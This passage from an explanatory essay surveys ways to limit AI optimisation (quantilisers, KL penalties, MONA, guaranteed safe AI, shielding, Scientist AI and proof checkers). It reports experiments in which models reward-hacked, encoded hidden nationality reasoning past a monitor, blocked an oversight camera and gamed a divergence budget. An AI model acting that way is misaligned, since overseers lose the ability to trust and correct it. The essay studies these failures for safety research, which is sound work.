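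The guarantee also covers only one choice. If a system makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. People making the same number of choices would have a risk of about 1%. Some harms take many steps, each of which looks harmless. If a planner quantilises each step separately, the factors multiply, as they do when a program repeatedly picks the best of n. Quantilising whole plans with q = 0.01 keeps the factor at 100, but requires a trusted distribution of whole plans.

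A poor trusted distribution limits what a quantiliser can achieve. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will find a cure at most once in ten million attempts. Lowering q to about two in a billion could raise that to one attempt in two, but the upper limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster would then be above 1, so it would give no protection. It is therefore hard to get both safety and extra ability on problems that people can hardly ever solve.

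Carey tested approximate quantilisers on three games with misleading scores. In one, the agent was supposed to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forwards, but its score measured how far the robot leaned. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned forwards and fell over. The quantilisers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human attempts. They beat the maximisers at all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot game with q set to 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which Taylor's guarantee applied. The guarantee covers an exact quantiliser, and a network trained on a few hundred games may not be close to one.

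### Penalties for departing from a base model

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found another weakness in the KL penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version, or base model. This weakness doesn't depend on heavy-tailed scores. It arises because the base model only approximates a person everyone trusts. If the penalty measured the distance from that person instead, it would be very effective, because any action the person would never take would carry an infinite penalty.

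Suppose a careful engineer never deletes backups, but a model trained on the engineer's work gives deletion a probability of 1% because that work doesn't rule it out. The model is a very good imitation by the usual measure, with a divergence of only 0.01 from the engineer. But an agent penalised for diverging from the model can delete the backups with certainty and incur a penalty of only 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100).

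Cohen and colleagues proved that this is a general problem in unfamiliar situations, even for an ideal learner. Their learner considers every program that might explain people's behaviour, and gives more weight to shorter ones. One program might predict that people will carry on as before. Another might make the same predictions until a certain event happens for the first time, and then predict that people will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both programs fit all the data collected before the event equally well. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent that then switches to maximising its reward incurs a single penalty of about 14, and almost no further penalty however long it continues.

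More training data helps little. Simple events that have never happened before become rarer as the data grows, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this decline is extremely slow. They compare it with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment in which a language model played a teacher and earned reward when its student's replies sounded positive. The base model, Mixtral, also played the student. The teacher had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 for each conversation. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the evaluator gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which silence was the natural continuation. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With a budget of 10, it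 moved towards silence less successfully.

GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teaching better than the budget-20 teacher's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the budget-10 teacher's in 85%. Lengthening the conversation made silence more common with the larger budget and no rarer with the smaller one. Developers should therefore limit the total divergence, because the average per word can be low even when the model's behaviour diverges sharply at the start. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward, but it shows that a fairly tight budget can permit behaviour that no ordinary teacher would show.

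### Pessimism

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. For example, suppose one model of a plant operator gives "wait" a probability of 0.7, "open the valve" 0.3 and "disable the alarm" 0, while a second model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cautious imitator waits with probability 0.6, opens the valve with probability 0.3, never disables the alarm, and asks for help with probability 0.1.

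If the set includes a correct model of the operator, a penalty for departing from this imitator is at least as strict as a penalty for departing from the operator. The chance of needing help also falls towards zero over time. But the exact method needs far too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They were reluctant to recommend using a handful of trained models where a catastrophe is possible, because the correct model might not be among them. They also expect the method to lose some ability, and aim for decent superhuman performance rather than the best possible.

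Designers can also treat scores pessimistically, as MOPO does by penalising uncertainty. Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-n follows the same principle by limiting how much more likely the search can make any answer. In their theory, drawing more samples under this limit does not make the result worse.

A simpler method is to run several evaluators and trust only the lowest score. If five evaluators each overrate one plan in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, all five will overrate the same plan only once in 10^15. But if all five share half of their mistakes, a search through 10,000 plans has a 99% chance of including at least one plan that they all overrate. Iyengar's results with language models as judges suggest that shared mistakes are likely when evaluators learn from similar data.

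### Meeting a target

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have proposed aspiration-based agents, which try to reach a target instead of the highest possible score. For each possible action, the agent works out the lowest and highest average results it could still achieve afterwards. It then chooses actions that keep the target within reach, and updates the target as it goes. For example, a delivery planner might aim for an average of 20 parcels a day when one plan delivers 15 and another 35. It can achieve this by using the smaller plan three days in four.

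Many combinations of plans usually meet a target, so designers can add other rules for choosing between them, such as preferring plans that change less of the world. A maximiser can use such rules only to break ties. Designers can also set a target for how certain the agent must be. An agent that needs only 95% certainty can stop counting, whereas Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

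These agents still depend on an accurate world model, and a modest target doesn't rule out an extreme plan. In the delivery example, the plan that delivers 35 parcels might be dangerous, and the planner would still use it one day in four. A target could also be too large. One commenter on quantilisers objected that an agent with a target of only a few trillion paperclips might still fight people who tried to stop it. Turner worried that a plan chosen at random from those above a high threshold might involve building a hostile superintelligence. A target removes the incentive to keep raising the score, but the designers still need a way to exclude bad plans that meet it.

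### Shortening the horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far ahead training can optimise. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is meant for reward hacks that take several steps, in which an early action prepares a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. MONA instead trains the agent to choose the action a in situation s that has the highest value of

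r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here r is the immediate reward, and A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still make long-term plans, but only when each step looks useful to the overseer, because it gets no credit if a trick works later.

Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In one, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs failed many of the researchers' own tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

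In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to accept it. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model signalled nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described one Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same income left very little to spare. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

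The experiment gives clearer evidence that a monitor can miss hidden reasoning than that monitoring teaches a model to hide it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid nationality. They think the model already had that tendency before this training.

The remaining experiment used a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon used one box to block the camera, then pushed both into the hole for twice the reward. An agent with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but often there was still a range of horizons at which it did so without blocking the camera.

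The overseer's estimate must not depend on what actually happens later. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the agent learned to influence that copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge.

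The main drawback of MONA is that an agent can't learn plans whose value people don't recognise in advance. In 2016, AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned it. In January 2025, they advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because monitoring was probably good enough. They gave this advice before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

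### Which limits suit an explicit optimiser?

| Limit | With an explicit optimiser | With a trained network | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantiliser | Change the rule that selects a plan | Train on the highest-scoring demonstrations, as an approximation | Can't go far beyond the trusted plans |
| Penalty towards a base model | Calculate the penalty for every candidate | Add the penalty to the training reward | Discourages good plans that are unfamiliar |
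| Pessimism | Score each candidate with several evaluators | Train on the cautious score | More computation and more requests for help |
| Target | Stop preferring plans that exceed it | Reward reaching the target, and hope the network stops there | Less output, even when more would be safe |
| Short horizon | Limit the search depth and use an evaluator trained on people's predictions | Train with MONA | Loses good plans that people don't understand |

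Most of these limits are easier to impose on an explicit optimiser than on a trained network, because engineers can change the search and check that it follows the new rule. A trained network may follow a rule during training but not elsewhere. Shortening the search may not shorten the planner's horizon, because an evaluator can estimate outcomes beyond the point where the search stops, as AlphaZero's does. To get MONA's protection, engineers would have to shorten the search and also train the evaluator on people's predictions.

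Even an exact quantiliser is only as safe as its trusted distribution, which in practice would probably be a language model. If reinforcement learning has trained that model to look for flaws in its graders, it may produce harmful plans much more often than people would. If 1% of its plans are harmful, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 gives no guarantee of safety, because every plan in the top 1% could be harmful. Designers would do better to draw candidates from a model that has had little reinforcement learning of this kind.

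### Would limited planners lose to maximisers?

Wei Dai also objected that if two AIs start with equal abilities and resources and only one of them maximises, the other will lose. Turner replied that maximising over every possible plan wastes effort, because the system has to defend its evaluator against its own search. The earlier examples of evaluator error give some idea of who is right. The table compares picking the highest-scoring of a million plans with using a quantiliser with q = 0.01. True values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

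| Evaluator's errors | True value of the best of a million | True value of the quantiliser's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, as large as the differences in true value | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Heavy-tailed, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x | about 0.03 | about 0.7 |

When errors are normally distributed, the quantiliser loses nearly half the possible benefit, so Wei Dai's objection is serious. When errors are heavy-tailed, the maximiser gains almost nothing and would do better with a weaker search. An exact verifier, such as a proof checker, makes no such errors, so limiting a proof search mostly wastes the verifier.

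Competition may still favour the maximiser even when its evaluator is poor. A company that earns money from the measured score can profit from a planner that exploits the evaluator, at least until customers notice. Similarly, if a harder search raises annual profits by 10% and adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe, the company gets all of the profit but bears only a small part of the expected harm. A limited planner could then be better for society and still lose to maximisers, unless regulators or insurers made the companies using them pay for the risk.

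## Can classical algorithms supply guarantees that learned models lack?

A quantiliser or a cautious evaluator makes a bad plan less likely, but neither can show that a particular plan is safe. A classical algorithm sometimes can, and this is the strongest reason to expect hybrids to lower risk. A learned model finds an answer by any method, and a short hand-written program checks it against an exact rule. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. People have to trust only the checker, which engineers can read, even if the network that produced the answer was error-prone, badly trained or deceptive.

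Testing gives weaker assurance. If a driverless car covers a million miles without an accident, its true accident rate could still plausibly be as high as three per million miles. Even that estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. The paper also compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering knowledge eventually cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

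### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The guaranteed safe AI proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Each part can be weak or strong.

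| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Equations proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by another AI | A formal definition of every relevant harm |
| Verifier | A few improvised tests | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure |

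Suppose a neural network controls a water tank and proposes switching off the outlet pump for ten minutes while electricity is expensive. With invented figures, the system would handle the proposal like this:

1. The world model states that incoming water raises the level by 2 to 4 cm a minute and that the pump lowers it by 5 cm a minute. The gauge reads 150 cm and may be wrong by up to 2 cm.
2. The specification requires the level to stay below 200 cm.
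3. The verifier calculates the worst case, which is 152 + 10 × 4 = 192 cm. It also shows that the pump can bring the level down again afterwards, because 5 is more than 4.
4. A small checking program confirms the certificate, and the pump switches off.

If the network's output had been 15 minutes, the worst case would have been 212 cm. The verifier could not have produced a certificate, and a simple backup controller would have kept the pump running.

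The world model gives a range for the inflow rather than a single prediction, and the proof covers every value in that range, including combinations that no test would try. But if a storm raises the inflow to 6 cm a minute, the tank can overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore include monitors in their design for a driverless car, to check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup if they don't. In the storm, the backup controller would turn the pump on, but the water would still rise by 1 cm a minute. If the monitor detected the change within the first minute, people would have about 40 minutes to take other action.

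Dalrymple and colleagues also give a rule for how uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a proof covering 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually learns that an action is dangerous by trying it and losing reward. Shielding avoids this by using an algorithm to work out in advance which actions could lead to a forbidden state, then blocking them in both training and use. A shield blocks these actions however much reward they would bring, unlike LeCun's guardrails, which a large enough benefit can outweigh.

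In the grid below, a robot has to get from the start to the goal. It can wait or move one square up, down, left or right. On a river square, the current carries it one square to the right whatever it does.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | bank | bank | start | bank |
| B | bridge | river | river | waterfall |
| C | bank | bank | goal | bank |

The algorithm begins with a list that contains only the forbidden square, B4. It then adds every square from which the robot has no sure way to avoid the squares already on it. It adds B3 because the current there leads to the waterfall, and then B2 because it leads to B3. It doesn't add the bridge, since the robot can step from it onto either bank. There are no more squares to add, so the algorithm stops.

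The shield blocks every move onto a listed square, so the robot can't go straight down from the start, even though B3 is not itself forbidden. It has to take the six-move route over the bridge, which it can learn by trial and error without going over the waterfall. If the map is right, the shield keeps the robot from going over however badly the network has learned.

Now suppose the bridge floods one day in 100, and the current then runs across it too. The map doesn't show this, so the shield lets the robot step onto the flooded bridge, and three moves later the robot goes over the waterfall. A robot that crosses once a day has a 97% chance of being lost within a year. The shield makes the map's mistake matter more, because it has closed every other crossing.

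Engineers could tell the algorithm that the bridge might be flooded at any time. It would then list all of row B, and the robot would be safe but could never reach the goal. A flood sensor would solve this problem for as long as it worked.

The number of states is another limit. This grid has 12, but a scene with ten objects that could each be in 100 places has 10^20, too many to check one by one. Engineers then have to group similar states, and the guarantee depends on the grouping not discarding any important details.

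### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple launched in 2024. Its original aims were to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

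ARIA has since moved the £18 million it had set aside for training special models for the programme to tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to pay a team to train special ones. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

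ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, according to its web page. They aim to produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects will finish, including one on how to make medicine supply chains more reliable.

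This brings the programme closer to what formal methods have already achieved. Ammann cites an earlier American programme that tested verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by testers. Such proofs used to require a great deal of expert work, which AI might now do. But proving that a program is secure is a narrower task than proving that an agent's actions are safe, so the new projects will provide little evidence about whether a gatekeeper could control a general-purpose agent.

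### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues instead proposed an AI that is not an agent. Their Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions about it, but would have no goals and no memory from one question to the next. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights each by how well the data support it. Its inference machine uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

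Suppose someone asks whether mixing two chemicals will cause an explosion. One theory, with a weight of 90%, puts the chance at 0.1%. Another, with a weight of 10%, puts it at 50%. The inference machine should output 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would output 0.1%.

The classical part of this design is the probability theory that defines the right answer, which a neural network has to approximate. The network's training objective has a single best solution, the probabilities implied by the data and the starting assumptions. More computation should bring the network closer to that solution and leave it less room to choose an answer for its effect on people. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computation, whereas a planner given more computation may find more of its evaluator's mistakes.

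But more computation doesn't replace missing knowledge. In the example, it would bring the estimate closer to 5.1%, but only more data could show which theory was true. If neither theory included the real hazard, the estimate would converge on the wrong number.

Scientist AI could also vet the actions of an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, a program uses Scientist AI to estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to build such a guardrail by further training an existing language model to identify ways a request could go wrong. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may easily bypass it.

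A later version of the design compares the risk if an answer is released with the risk if it is withheld, so that answers aren't blocked because of dangers that would exist anyway. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, measure the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. If an answer raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise by 2.3, so a limit of 1 would block it. But if the risk is already 50%, the same limit would allow an answer that raised it to 73%. Designers would probably want to limit the absolute increase as well.

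### LawZero's safety case

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero's main result so far is the 2026 paper's mathematical argument about the risk that training gives the predictor hidden goals. Scientist AI's design includes two safeguards against this risk.

One safeguard is to label claims in the training data as claims. If a website says a mushroom is edible, the data record only that the website said so, and the predictor has to infer from all the evidence whether the mushroom is edible. The predictor therefore learns to explain what people write instead of repeating it. The other safeguard is never to reward the predictor during training for what happens after people use its answers. Developers can't even choose between versions based on how well they perform in use.

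The central theorem can be written as

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training scores, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. These figures are invented. The paper argues that R and C are both small but doesn't measure them.

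The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a plan could succeed only when the predictor underestimated the danger in 20 separate checks, and each error had an independent 1% chance, all 20 would occur once in 10^40 cases. But errors can share a cause. KataGo misjudged one kind of ring throughout its search tree without any plan to lose, and one gap in a predictor's knowledge might likewise affect all 20 checks. The case for a small C is stronger because training gives no direct reward for causing harm, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an optimiser hidden in the predictor's weights remains a concern.

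The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the data, so it doesn't cover hazards the data don't reveal. The paper lists requirements for the labelling method but doesn't give a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the paper proposes experiments to test them.

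An experiment listed on LawZero's research page tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence was affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances is a technique that developers sometimes use in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might detect that it is being trained. Such detection would be a problem for safety tests, but the experiment isn't evidence about whether Scientist AI works.

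LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate aim is to build a guardrail that developers can attach to existing models. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that it has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the two governments. LawZero plans to spend some of the money on computing, which should let it test the design at a larger scale.

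### Where the guarantees can fail

A society is much harder to model than a water tank. To prove that a chatbot's advice will never hurt anyone, the verifier would need a model of who reads the advice and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and readable. They suggest treating people like the inflow to the tank, by listing a range of things they might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. This works only if the range is fairly narrow, because nobody can prove any advice safe if readers might do anything at all.

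Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI capable of carrying out a complicated plan against humanity would have to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because such an AI would need to predict the results of one plan, while a proof has to cover everything the system might do, in a form that people can check. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

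Specifications can be incomplete even when the model is accurate. The tank's specification doesn't mention where the pumped water goes, so the verifier would approve a discharge that flooded a road. Ammann expects AI to do more of the proving over time, leaving people to check the specifications and assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system where its parts are hard to define. For example, it is easier to say that a car must not hit anyone than to define correct recognition of a pedestrian.

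They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely. Once the tank is sure to stay below 200 cm, the controller gains nothing by making it even safer. The household robot had no such stopping point and kept finding reasons to confine the child. Some specifications that matter for catastrophic risk are also fairly simple, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser be unable to make any pathogen on a list. That would not stop someone from making an unlisted pathogen, but it would remove some of the best-known dangers.

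A capable optimiser may also exploit what the model leaves out, as planners do with errors in learned world models. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems this way, using physical properties of the hardware. They propose verifying the hardware as well and building in sensors that reveal tampering. This makes attacks harder, but the proofs about the hardware rely on a physical model, which could also have gaps.

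A system without goals can still affect what it predicts. Suppose savers will stay calm if Scientist AI gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, but rush to withdraw their money if it gives a 90% chance. Either prediction could then be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking about an imagined world in which the prediction has no effect. The 2026 paper leaves the choice to separate code whose rules people can inspect.

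Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by putting it in a loop, as with the text predictor in the tiger essay. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger and propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to block risky questions and answers, along with security measures and laws. These could work well for a service that LawZero or a regulator controls, but not against a thief with a complete copy of the system. The 2026 safety case doesn't cover misuse or agents built around the predictor.

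### Why mathematics is different

A proof checker doesn't need a model of people or the weather. In Lean, the specification is the statement of a theorem, and the certificate is its proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be just a few hundred lines long. Mathematicians could therefore rely on an enormous proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it all, provided they trusted the checker, its axioms and the formal statement of the theorem.

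A sound proof checker lets people trust the correctness of proofs found by even a very powerful search. Unlike a learned evaluator, which can overrate a candidate, the checker accepts only valid proofs, however long the search ran and whatever produced the candidates. A strong search might find a bug in the checker, but people can run the proof through several independently written checkers, and an invalid proof would have to pass all of them.

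Software comes close to mathematics in this respect. In the 2025 interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple said that AI systems would find a proof checker much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Requiring a proof that a graphics-chip program always computes the right output would have ruled out the fake programs that did no work. It would not have stopped the programs that tampered with the clock, because the proof would not cover speed. A specification for software can also be wrong. If it requires a sorting program only to return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it.

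A correct result can still be dangerous. For example, a proof checker would accept a valid proof that a method breaks a cipher banks rely on. The checker also doesn't control what else the system that wrote the proof can do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training a theorem-proving AI only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it interact only with a proof checker, so that it would know little about the outside world and have no way to act in it. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general-purpose model, so although Lean made its proof trustworthy, people who let it run programs or send messages need other safeguards.
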